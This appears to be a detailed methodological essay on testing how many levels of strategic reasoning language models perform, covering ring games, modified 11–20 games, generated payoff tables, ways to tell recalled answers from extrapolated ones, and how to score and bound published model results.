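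A wider range also allows a matched pair. Unlike the linear games, Ring 11–20 has wraps, five players and two neighbours to keep track of, and a low score could come from any of these differences. If the ring game has choices from 1 to 40 and keeps its bonuses of 10 and 3, the sequence is 40, 37, 34, 31, 38, 35 and so on. If the larger bonus is raised from 10 to 35, going down by 3 earns more than going up by 7 against every number, and more than taking 40 at every level up to 10, so the sequence falls steadily from 40 to 10.

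The two prompts differ in one number. A model that extrapolates gives the same answers to both, and these are all correct in the steady version but wrong from level 4 onward in the version with wraps. A model that fails only the version with wraps is probably extrapolating, while one that fails both has trouble with the ring or the length of the chain.

### The formula behind a modular sequence

A wrap defeats a model that continues a constant step. It doesn't force a model to take every step, because the sequence still has a formula:

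a(k) = 11 + ((9 - 3k) mod 10),

where "mod 10" means the remainder, from 0 to 9, after division by 10. For level 9, 9 - 27 is -18, the remainder is 2, and the answer is 13.

An even shorter route is to use the last digit of 7 × k, which always matches the last digit of the answer because going down 3 on a cycle of ten is the same as going up 7. Since 7 × 9 = 63, level 9 chooses 13, and since 7 × 4 = 28, level 4 chooses 18. The first two values aren't enough to show this because, as Zhang and Sarkar note, they fit equally well with a sequence that keeps falling. But a model that has seen one wrap can guess the cycle and get every later level with one multiplication.

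As in the 50-to-70 game, the shortcut is legitimate if the model derives it from the payoffs, but a model that gets it only from the sequence of last digits (0, 7, 4, 1, 8) is still extrapolating, though from a better pattern.

A cycle of ten is probably the easiest for a language model to spot. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict each number's remainder from the vectors that eight pretrained models use to represent the numbers up to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored above 99 for division by 10 in all eight models. For division by 7, it scored 84 in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, and near chance in the other seven. Fu and colleagues didn't test division by 13.

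A model may contain this information without using it. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) provides more direct evidence by tracing how a model adds two numbers. Some parts of the network estimate the size of the answer, and others work out its remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) likewise describes models' internal representation of numbers as a spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100. These mechanisms are well suited to a sequence whose last digit follows a regular pattern.

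The cycle of 13 removes the regularity in the last digit, but the sequence still has a formula, which becomes 8 + ((12 - 5k) mod 13). A model that writes out its working can evaluate that in one line. I would still prefer 13 to 10, mainly because the pattern is harder to notice before the model has understood the payoffs.

### How networks learn to skip steps

Research on small networks suggests that training tends to produce shortcuts of this kind when a network has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, so a transformer answering this way can't add a layer for each extra step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers simulate machines that move between a finite number of states by fixed rules. Iterated best response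 in a finite game is a machine of this kind, with actions as states. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of steps it simulates.

They proved that such shortcuts always exist. For a counter that goes round a cycle, one layer is enough, because the network can add up all the moves in parallel and then take the remainder. This is essentially the Ring 11–20 formula. They also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 of these machines, with 100 moves in each sequence. On every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

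The shortcuts were less reliable on sequences unlike those in training. A network that learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s became less accurate when the number of 1s was unusual, apparently because it had memorised whether each total it met in training was odd or even. It also did badly on longer sequences. Training the network to write down intermediate states and biasing it towards recent text produced a step-by-step solution that worked in both cases.

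*Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fan, Chi and Rudnicky, 2023) found a similar weakness in a different type of network, which processes its input in order. Four network designs, three existing and one new, were trained to add digits and take the remainder after division by 5. All four were nearly perfect on 40-digit sequences, the length used in training. On 500-digit sequences, the three existing designs scored 0.27, and guessing would score 0.20. The new design, built for such tasks, scored 1.00. An evaluator who tested only 40-digit sequences would have rated all four about equal.

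Depth tests carry the same risk, and nobody outside the developer knows which depths appeared in a model's training data. Human players rarely reason past three steps, so worked examples at depth 9 are presumably much rarer than at depth 2. This is a reason to test deep levels as well as wraps.

These findings don't transfer directly to the models in Zhang and Sarkar's tests, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to solve multi-step arithmetic without written steps. It learned to reason step by step only when every training problem followed the same pattern. When the patterns varied, it overfit to one and failed on the others. I infer that forbidding written reasoning changes what an evaluation tests and makes shortcuts more likely.

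### A shuffled cycle in a payoff table

The evaluator can remove the arithmetic by putting the cycle in random order and giving the payoffs as a table. In this small example, the model picks a row and the opponent picks a column, each from A to E.

| Your choice | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
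| C | 2 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The opponent faces the same payoffs, and level 0 plays A. The best response to A is D, which pays 9. The best response to D is B, which pays 12. Against B it is E, which pays 14, and against E it is C, which pays 8. The sequence is therefore A, D, B, E, C, and then A again, and the first few letters give no basis for predicting the next one.

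In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's table, the deepest answer had the largest payoff. In a cycle it doesn't have to, because a cycle has no end point. Here the largest payoff is the 14 in row E, the level-3 answer. The evaluator can move the largest payoff to another row without changing the sequence, because adding the same amount to every payoff in a column doesn't change the best response to that column. For example, adding 8 to every payoff in column C makes the 15 in row A the largest.

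A model could still skip steps by combining them. From the table it can work out that two best responses lead from A to B and two more lead from B to C, which gives the level-4 answer in two jumps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found similar behaviour in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, where they trained language models to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and examined the networks' internal activity. The models merged neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, and some first narrowed the possibilities by checking whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that any model followed the rearrangements one at a time.

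I don't think merging steps is a problem for the evaluator, because the answer still depends on the best response at every level. The evaluator can easily check this by changing one payoff in the middle of the chain. If E's payoff against D is 13 instead of 8, level 2 chooses E instead of B, and the level-3 answer changes from E to C. A model that has followed the payoffs will change its answer too.

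The more serious objection is that the table may test only lookup. A model can reach any depth without reasoning about an opponent by repeatedly finding the largest number in a column and moving to the column with that row's letter. Following such a chain may also require different abilities from the numerical games. In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026), transformers that run the same layers repeatedly did better than shallow ones at a chain of 32 lookups, but extra repetitions didn't help them count beyond the range they were trained on. The lookup result is tentative because it comes from a single training run.

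Models can also fail at the lookup itself. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models an explicit list of 80 rules, such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", and had them follow a series of actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still at 100 percent after 50 steps when the rules covered 40 states and 2 actions, but it fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, when they covered 2 states and 40 actions. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. Stronger models have appeared since, but the result suggests that a big payoff table could make a model's reasoning look shallow when the model has only misread a cell.

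### The same steps with no opponents

Samiei and colleagues' task has no players in it, only rules to follow. A control of that kind would help with the numerical games as well, because a wrong answer in Ring 11–20 could come from misunderstanding the neighbours, from choosing the wrong reply or from losing track of the chain. I would run three versions of the same problem:

| Version | What the model is given | What it has to work out |
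|---|---|---|
| Game | The players, the payoffs and the neighbours' level | How many rounds of replies there are, the best reply in each, and the result |
| Scoring puzzle | A starting number of 20 and a formula for scoring replacements | The best replacement in each round, and the result |
| Bare rule | A starting number of 20, with "subtract 3 from 14 or more, otherwise add 7" | The result |

In the scoring puzzle, the model replaces the current number with whichever number from 1 to 20 scores highest. A replacement scores its own value, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the current number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above. The calculation is the same as in the game, but there is no other player to reason about.

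A model that can't manage a long chain will do badly on all three versions. A model that extrapolates will pass the bare rule, which spells out the wrap, but will answer 8 at level 4 in both the puzzle and the game. If a model solves the puzzle but not the game, its difficulty is in reasoning about the players. It may not see that neighbours at level 8 require nine rounds. The puzzle should ask for the number that replaces the one reached after eight rounds, instead of asking for nine rounds directly, so that the risk of miscounting is the same as in the game.

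Equal success on the puzzle and the game is harder to interpret. I think it can still be evidence of strategic reasoning, even if the model solved a maths problem in both cases, because turning a description of other players into the right maths problem is most of what strategic reasoning requires here. But the wording of the game has to leave that step to the model. For neighbours at level 4 and above, Zhang and Sarkar explain in the prompt that each level best-responds to the one below, all the way down to level 0. That is nearly the instruction for the puzzle, so a correct answer at those depths shows that the model can find best responses and chain them, but gives little evidence about whether it would have thought to do so unprompted.

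## Ruling out remembered solutions

Zhang and Sarkar print the full Ring 11–20 response sequence. A model that saw it in training can answer correctly at every target depth from 1 to 9 without comparing any payoffs. The jumps at levels 4 and 7 don't rule this out, because a model that recalls the sequence doesn't need to extrapolate from the first few values.

Recall and extrapolation need different tests because they fail under different conditions. A model that extrapolates goes wrong where the pattern breaks, while a model that recalls its answer from text about a famous game goes wrong when the prompt describes a different game. The 50-to-70 game can expose recall but not extrapolation. Ring 11–20 can expose extrapolation, but it can't rule out recall in models trained after its publication in August 2026.

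### Anonymous payoff tables

One way to rule out recall is to use games that nobody has written about. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each game was a table of random payoffs with no name or story. The model had to propose a Nash equilibrium by assigning a probability to every action of both players.

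To score an answer, Nie and colleagues calculate how much each player could gain by switching to their best action while the other player keeps to the proposed probabilities:

exploitability = (row player's gain + column player's gain) / (2 × payoff range)

Exploitability is 0 at an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If a model proposes that both players always show heads, the row player can't do better, but the column player can switch to tails and turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1, a gain of 2. Each player's payoff range is 2, so the exploitability is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

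The model had four attempts at each game, and a game counted as solved if the best attempt had an exploitability below 0.10. Even by this generous measure, it solved only 34 percent of 2×2 games, 18 percent of 3×3 games and 2 percent of 5×5 games, with 50 games of each size. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the 2×2 figure to 10 percent, perhaps because the model used the examples as templates. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst-case payoff solved 72 percent of the 2×2 games.

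These results show that the model was bad at computing equilibria under these conditions. They are weaker evidence that it relied on memory in named games. Nie and colleagues report perfect accuracy on textbook games, but they support this only with a chart and don't list the games or explain how they scored them. The classic games they mention, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have equilibria in which each player picks a single action. Few random 5×5 games do, so the anonymous games were probably harder as well as unfamiliar. A cleaner comparison would present the same payoffs with and without the game's name.

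The model also had to answer in a strict machine-readable format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced valid answers only 8 percent of the time and solved almost nothing, so Nie and colleagues reasonably don't treat its result as a measure of its reasoning. Formatting errors may also explain some of the smaller model's failures. Finding an equilibrium is also a different task from taking k steps of best response. A model that fails to balance five probabilities against each other could still take nine steps of best response, each of which requires finding the largest number in a column.

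Nie and colleagues then trained the model on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games, which raised its success on 5×5 games to 61 percent. To check whether training had taught a method, they shuffled the rows and columns, and separately rescaled the payoffs or added a constant to all of them. A sound method should do equally well after any of these changes. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by less than 0.06. Depth tests could use the same checks, but passing them isn't enough, because a player who gives every action the same probability passes perfectly and solves 4 percent of 5×5 games.

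They also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding dominated actions, which a player can rule out because another action always gives a higher payoff. The model trained on solved games succeeded in 95 percent of these, but in only 1 percent of ordinary 12×12 games. When the added rows and columns were random, which changes the solution, it succeeded in 6 percent. So the model can't be failing because of the table's size. But the added rows had lower payoffs than anything in the original 3×3 game, so the model may have discarded them just because the numbers were small.

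An evaluator can use the same kind of padding to disguise a known game. Copying an existing row and subtracting 1 from each payoff in the copy makes the padding less conspicuous. The copy always has a lower payoff than the original row, so no player above level 0 chooses it and the response sequence stays the same.

### Familiar games with new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changes the payoffs in two famous games. In its original Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation gives each player 4 points, joint defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 1. The modified version raises the payoff for joint cooperation to 6 and lowers the lone defector's to 4. This turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where defecting is no longer always better and each player does best by matching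 the other's choice.

Each match lasted 16 rounds, so constant joint cooperation gives each player 64 points in the original game and 96 in the changed one. Against copies of themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the original game, scoring 64, and nearly always scored 96 after the change. Georgousis and colleagues interpret the 96 as sensitivity to the new incentives, but a model that cooperates regardless of the payoffs would get the same scores.

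DeepSeek R1 mostly defected in the original game. After the change, its average scores against itself were between 32 (the score when both players always defect) and 58. A model that remembers "defect" as the solution would score this way, but so would a cautious model that expects its opponent to defect. Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to defect in the original game, and its averages in the changed game ranged from 35 to 96 depending on the prompts.

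Renaming the actions without changing the payoffs had little effect on the stronger models, though Mistral Large became less consistent. The captions on the results for the renamed game and the game with both names and payoffs changed appear to be swapped, since two copies of a model can't both average 96 under the original payoffs.

Georgousis and colleagues tested models on a version of rock-paper-scissors with triple the stakes when rock meets paper. In the usual game, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. With the new stakes, it is to play scissors three fifths of the time and rock and paper a fifth each. Many models stayed close to equal thirds, which loses an average of two thirds of a point per round against an opponent who always plays paper. This looks more like a remembered strategy than reasoning about the new stakes, although a model that can't work out the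 new proportions might also mix evenly. The change is also tricky to score, because they look for a shift towards actions with higher rewards, while the equilibrium shifts towards scissors, the only action whose own payoffs stayed the same.

Tripling those stakes does not improve a depth test, because it leaves every best response unchanged and every remembered level-k answer correct. An evaluator needs to check that the best responses have changed, since they can stay the same even when the equilibrium moves.

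Zhang and Sarkar cite this work as evidence that models keep playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium changes. This description fits the rock-paper-scissors results better than the Prisoner's Dilemma results.

### Questions where memory and payoffs disagree

Changing a game's rules reveals recall only on questions where the remembered answer differs from the correct one, and a test may contain few of these. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had this problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points.

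Players following the human habit and players following the new payoffs would both reject an offer of 25 and accept 45, differing only on offers between about 30 and 40. When models made the offers, seven of nine never made one in that range, so Bin Tareaf gave 12 small and mid-sized models a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50, in which 33 and 37 could distinguish the two strategies. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained specifically to reason, reliably rejected offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more.

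Memory also seems to have affected how Qwen3-32B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf altered so that cooperating had the higher payoff in every round. The model never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the original game, but in the altered version defecting lowers the player's payoff.

Asking a model whether it recognises a game is no substitute for tests like these. Bin Tareaf tried it, and the models' answers didn't predict how they played.

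### Changes that break the 11–20 game

In the original 11–20 game, a player earns a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. This version distinguishes ten depths of reasoning, but changing a single rule can reduce that to only a few.

| Change | Response sequence | Depths it separates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 19, … 11, then 20 | 0 to 9 |
| Requests run from 51 to 60 | 60, 59, … 51, then 60 | 0 to 9 |
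| Bonus of 5 instead of 20 | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, then a tie between 15 and 20 | 0 to 4 |
| Bonus for exactly 5 less | 20, 15, then 20 | 0 and 1 |
| Bonus for exceeding the other player | 20, then 20 | 0 only |

Moving the range preserves all ten depths, but it rules out only a remembered number. A model that remembers the rule "ask for one less" still answers correctly at every target depth from 1 to 9. Requiring a gap of 5 instead of 1 makes that rule wrong, but then level 2 plays the same action as level 0.

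The last row comes from Bin Tareaf, who wanted to know whether models would follow the new payoffs or reproduce the human choices, which peak at 17. The change suits that question but can't measure depth of reasoning, because nobody can request more than 20, so players at every level of reasoning would request 20.

Zhang and Sarkar avoid these problems by widening the range along with the gap and checking the whole sequence. Their smaller bonus, for a number exactly 1 below the opponent's, also helps diagnose errors. Every level's action in the 50-to-70 game is even, so a model that applies the remembered rule submits an odd number. The evaluator can tell this mistake from a miscounted level, which gives an even number.

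### A new game for every trial

A single altered game can end up in training text like the original, however carefully it was changed. A program can generate a new game for each trial, but random payoffs alone won't distinguish many depths of reasoning. Suppose two players have the same ten actions and the same random payoff table. Each action's best response is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the chance that a sequence of best responses reaches all ten before repeating one is 9/10 × 8/10 × … × 1/10, or about one in 2,800. On average, the sequence reaches fewer than four different actions.

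It is much more efficient to choose the sequence first and build the table around it:

1. Put the actions in a random order, starting with the level-0 action.
2. Fill the table with random payoffs, with no two equal in the same column.
3. In each column, swap the largest payoff into the row of the action that comes next in the order. The last action leads back to the first.
4. Give the actions new names and shuffle the order in which the prompt lists them.
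5. List the best responses from the finished table to confirm that no action repeats too soon.

Ten actions with a fixed starting point can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a model is unlikely to have seen the order it gets. For games with numbers, the program can draw the range, gaps and bonuses at random. The program should keep only games that distinguish between enough depths of reasoning and in which the remembered rule gives a wrong answer at every depth tested.

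Renaming helps rule out remembered solutions, but it isn't enough by itself. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game in its prompts and had models answer B or Y, for blue or yellow. A model could still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

The names and order of the choices can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to memory. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recoded the choices in rock-paper-scissors because models may favour particular labels. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A lower score after one renaming is therefore weak evidence of recall, and an evaluator should average over several names and orders.

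The test should also include the familiar game, unchanged, at the same target depths. Suppose a model gets 95 percent right in the original 11–20 game and 60 percent in the 50-to-70 game. If most of its errors in the altered game are 1 below the opponent's number, it is probably applying the remembered rule. If the errors are scattered, that game may just be harder, since it has a second bonus to compare. Similar scores in both games would suggest that the model didn't need to remember the original, but it could still have extrapolated, because both sequences have a constant step.

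### Altering a known game or inventing one

An altered game can be compared with its familiar version and often with decades of human results. But memory can interfere with reasoning as well as replace it. A model that could solve the 50-to-70 game if it were new may answer "one less" because the rules look familiar, and its score will then understate how deeply it can reason. An invented game avoids this interference, but it has no human results for comparison, and a low score may only mean that the model misunderstood the rules.

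I would use both the altered game and the invented game, and give more weight to the invented one when estimating how deeply a model can reason. The altered game is better for testing whether a model checks the payoffs when a game resembles a familiar one.

An invented game loses its main advantage once people publish and discuss it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates strategic environments by program, partly because benchmarks built on fixed games may stop distinguishing models as they improve. Publishing a generator reveals less than publishing a game, since each trial still has new answers. But developers can train on its output, and the results from Nie and colleagues show how much that can help. A model trained this way may be skilled only at that family of games, even though it isn't recalling answers. An evaluator should therefore keep at least one family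 of games private.

A published game can still serve as the familiar version in a comparison. An evaluator could test a model trained after August 2026 by comparing its score on Ring 11–20 with its score on unpublished ring games that have other gaps and cycle lengths. A much higher score on Ring 11–20 would suggest recall, provided the other games are no harder. The evaluator can check their relative difficulty using models trained before the paper appeared, because those models can't have learned the sequence from it.

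## Stating the opponent's depth and scoring the answer

The most direct way to set a target depth is to tell the model how deeply its opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar did this with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In this *stated-depth condition*, which they call "recursive", each model played all four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, with 20 trials for each combination of game and level. This gave 800 trials per model, at target depths from 1 to 10.

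Every prompt asks the model to act as a rational player, think step by step and submit a number. It gives the rules first and then describes the opponent. For opponents up to level 3, the description contains no level number, so the model has to count the levels from the way the sentences nest. A level-2 opponent, for example, assumes that the model is a basic strategist, who best-responds to players who naively maximise their base payoff. From level 4 up, the description includes the level number, the rule that links each level to the one below, and how a level-0 player behaves.

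The opponent descriptions in the 50-to-70 game and Ring 11–20 don't reveal any numbers or moves, but those in the other two games do. In the auction, the level-2 opponent expects the minimum bid that beats a non-bidder, and in the Nash demand game it expects someone who "slightly undercuts a greedy maximizer". A model can take the first best response directly from those descriptions, so the shallow depths in these two games test less than they appear to.

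### Turning a number into a depth

In Ring 11–20, levels 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Zhang and Sarkar record an answer at depth k if it exactly equals a(k), for k from 0 to 10. If the neighbours are level 5 and choose 15, the target depth is 6 and the correct answer is 12.

| Answer | Recorded depth | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | yes | yes |
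| 15 | 5 | no | yes |
| 19 | 7 | no | yes |
| 17 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | none, because no level chooses it | no | no |
| 20 | none, because it fits levels 0 and 10 | no | no |

A model that subtracts 3 six times gets an answer of 2. Fractions and numbers outside the range match no depth and count as wrong. A trial that ends without an answer also counts as wrong, so a model can't raise its score by declining to play. Zhang and Sarkar exclude a trial only if a technical error interrupted it.

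They also exclude target depth 10 in the Ring, where the correct answer is the ambiguous 20. This lowers the scores. In the stated-depth and past-play conditions combined, the models submitted 20 in 230 of the 320 trials at that depth, and counting those trials would have raised DeepSeek's overall Ring accuracy from 39.4 to 44.1 percent.

The remaining nine depths are hard to get right by luck. By my count, a model choosing at random from 1 to 20 would be exactly right 5 percent of the time and within one level about 14 percent of the time. A model that always reasoned to the same depth would be right at one of the nine depths. Shallow reasoning did much better in an early test by Gandhi and colleagues, where a model that planned only for a naive opponent got nearly four fifths of 35 games right, although the opponent reasoned two levels deep. Each player had two actions, so the best response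 to a naive opponent was often also the best response to the deeper one.

The Ring also makes it easier to distinguish miscounted levels from arithmetic errors when scoring. Adjacent levels choose numbers that are 3 or 7 apart, and numbers that are 1 apart belong to levels at least 3 apart. In the auction, each level bids 1 more than the last, so a model that makes an addition error of 1 appears to have miscounted by one level.

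### What the models scored

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ring, exact | Ring, within one level | 50-to-70 game, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1 | 97.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 86.0 | 98.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 80.6 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.7 | 89.4 | 89.5 |

Extrapolation would do very well in the 50-to-70 game, but the two baselines for it in the Ring are only 33 and 44 percent. Qwen and DeepSeek scored 5 and 3 points lower in the Ring than in the 50-to-70 game, so whatever method they use in the Ring mostly works despite the wraps. They may still extrapolate in the 50-to-70 game.

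Gemma lost 17 points, which could be due to the wraps or to the Ring's extra players and second bonus. The matched pair of ring games described earlier, which differ only in the size of one bonus, would help decide between these explanations.

Sonnet's within-one accuracy of 97.8 percent rules out extrapolation. An extrapolator's wrong answers in the Ring match no depth, so its within-one accuracy would be no higher than its exact accuracy. Sonnet's exact accuracy was 41.1 percent, which falls between the two baselines and would suggest extrapolation if it were the only measure.

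### How much extrapolation the scores allow

The within-one scores also put an upper limit on how often each model extrapolated. Zhang and Sarkar don't calculate this limit, so the arithmetic here is mine.

A model that subtracts 3 every time is right at target depths 1 to 3, and its answers match no depth after that. Suppose a model extrapolated in a share q of its trials, spread evenly over the nine depths. Two thirds of those trials would miss by more than one level, so

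within-one accuracy ≤ 1 - 2q/3, and therefore q ≤ 1.5 × (1 - within-one accuracy).

For Gemma, the cap is 1.5 × (1 - 0.806), or about 29 percent. It is about 16 percent for DeepSeek and 3 percent for Sonnet and Qwen.

The cap on extrapolation depends on the assumption of an even spread only at depths 1 to 3, where extrapolated answers are correct and so cannot be detected from the score. The percentages imply that Sonnet missed by more than one level in 4 of its 180 Ring trials, Qwen in 3, DeepSeek in 19 and Gemma in 35. Each model had about 120 trials at depths 4 to 9, so at most 35 of Gemma's 120, again 29 percent, could have been extrapolations, however the extrapolation was spread.

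A more serious assumption is that the model submits whatever the constant step gives. At depths 7 to 9 the result is zero or negative, and a model might detect this and recompute its answer from the payoffs. Other kinds of extrapolator also give wrong answers at fewer depths. The next table gives the cap for each kind as a percentage of all trials, assuming the same even spread.

| What the model does | Depths that expose it | Sonnet | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma |
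|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues its own move and submits the result | 4 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 29 |
| Continues the neighbours' move, then works out one reply | 5 to 9 | 4 | 3 | 19 | 35 |
| Continues its own move, but recovers when the result is out of range | 4 to 6 | 7 | 5 | 32 | 58 |
| Repeats "three drops of 3, then a rise of 7" | 7 | 20 | 15 | 95 | no cap |

Sonnet and Qwen therefore can't have relied much on a constant step in the Ring under any of the first three descriptions. The scores don't rule out that a model found the repeating pattern of drops and rises. They also don't limit how much a model could have relied on the modular formula, since the formula is right at every depth.

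All of these figures are upper bounds, because they assume that every large miss came from extrapolation. Zhang and Sarkar report that Gemma tends to fail at target depths 9 and 10, so it may have lost track of a long chain instead. Anyone could replace the upper bounds with actual counts by searching the released logs for answers of 8 at depth 4, 5 at depth 5 and 2 at depth 6.

### One level short

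Sonnet failed by miscounting levels. In the Ring, its answer was off by exactly one level in 102 of 180 trials. According to Zhang and Sarkar, it tends to play one level below the target at every depth beyond 4. A model that was always right up to depth 4 and always one level short after that would score 44 percent in the Ring and 40 percent in the other games. Sonnet's scores were fairly close to this, at 41 percent in the Ring and 49 to 54 percent in the others.

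For example, against a level-5 opponent in the 50-to-70 game, Sonnet's typical mistake would be to expect the opponent to choose 62 instead of 60, and so to answer 60 instead of 58. The belief it states is also one level too low, so it isn't just copying the opponent's number. It usually works out each best response correctly but works out one too few.

I can think of two explanations. Sonnet may count the naive player as level 1 instead of level 0, as some of the research literature does, or it may take the level in the prompt as a description of how it should play. Either would make it one level short at any depth. A model that sometimes lost its place in a long chain should instead fall further behind as the chain gets longer. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes errors of that kind in networks trained on the Collatz sequence, where each number follows from the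 last by a simple rule. Those networks also underestimated the number of steps, but by varying amounts. In one set of 1,473 errors, they were short by two steps in 22 percent of cases and by three in 13 percent.

Sonnet may also have had less opportunity to reason. Zhang and Sarkar requested reasoning mode for Gemma and Qwen, but left Sonnet and DeepSeek at their providers' default settings. DeepSeek did well anyway, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the two defaults differ.

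An answer that misses by one level can earn less than one that ignores the other players. When the neighbours in the Ring choose 15, the correct answer of 12 earns 22. Sonnet's typical answer would be 15, which gets no bonus and earns 15, while a player who ignored the neighbours and chose 20 would earn 20. Within-one accuracy helps an evaluator diagnose errors, but exact accuracy is the better guide to how well the model plays.

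### Separating the wording from the depth

Sonnet's errors begin at target depth 5, where the prompt starts naming the opponent's level. Target depths 1 to 4 correspond to opponents at levels 0 to 3. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth. In the Ring, the first wrap comes at depth 4, so the pattern breaks, the wording changes and the chain gets longer at nearly the same point.

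A crossed design would describe every opponent both with a level number and without one, so it would include prompts such as "Your opponents are Level 2" and prompts that describe a level-7 player without using a number. With 20 repetitions of each description at nine depths, that is 360 Ring trials per model.

If stating the level as a number is the problem, Sonnet will also fall short at shallow depths when the prompt names the level. It will answer 14 instead of 11 when told that its neighbours are level 2. It will also do better at deep levels when the prompt avoids numbers. If depth is the problem, the wording will make little difference, and Sonnet will be right about level-2 neighbours and wrong about level-7 neighbours in both versions. Sonnet may also fail only when the prompt states a deep level as a number, in which case both factors matter.

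Renumbering the levels would help show why Sonnet falls short. If the prompt called the naive player level 1, the level 5 opponent would become level 6. A model that always counts from 1 would then answer correctly, while one that takes the opponent's level as its own would still be one level short.

The main difficulty with a crossed design is that a description with seven or eight nested clauses is hard for anyone to follow, so a model might fail because it misread the sentence. I would add a third version that lists the players in order, without level numbers or nested clauses: A ignores the others, B best-responds to A, C best-responds to B, and so on, ending with "your neighbours play like H".

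Nested wording can also make a question look deeper than it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that ask what one character in a story thinks another character thinks. A question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knows that the others watched, the answer is the cake's new location, and a model can give it without working through the nested beliefs.

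You et al. measure depth by counting the separate events needed to settle the successive layers. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 2.5 percent of the fourth-order questions needed four such events. In a game where every level has its own action, however, each added clause changes the correct answer. An evaluator still has to check that the wording doesn't give away a step, as it does in the auction and the Nash demand game.

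### How precise the scores are

For proportions, Zhang and Sarkar use Wilson intervals. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of trials, the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n), is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. For Qwen's within-one score of 98.3 percent, it would extend to 100.2 percent. The Wilson interval runs from about 95 to 99 percent for that score, and from 34 to 48 percent for Sonnet's exact score of 41.1 percent.

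This uncertainty also affects the caps on extrapolation. If I use the lower end of each Wilson interval for within-one accuracy, the cap for a model that continues its own move rises to 8 percent for Sonnet, 7 for Qwen, 24 for DeepSeek and 39 for Gemma.

These intervals are still too narrow because they treat every trial as independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that Wilson intervals rest on this assumption and so don't suit grouped questions. In the stated-depth condition, the 20 repetitions at each depth of a game use exactly the same prompt, and Zhang and Sarkar set the models to vary little between attempts, so a model that gets a prompt wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If all 20 answers always agreed, each group would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, and the Ring would provide nine observations instead of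 180.

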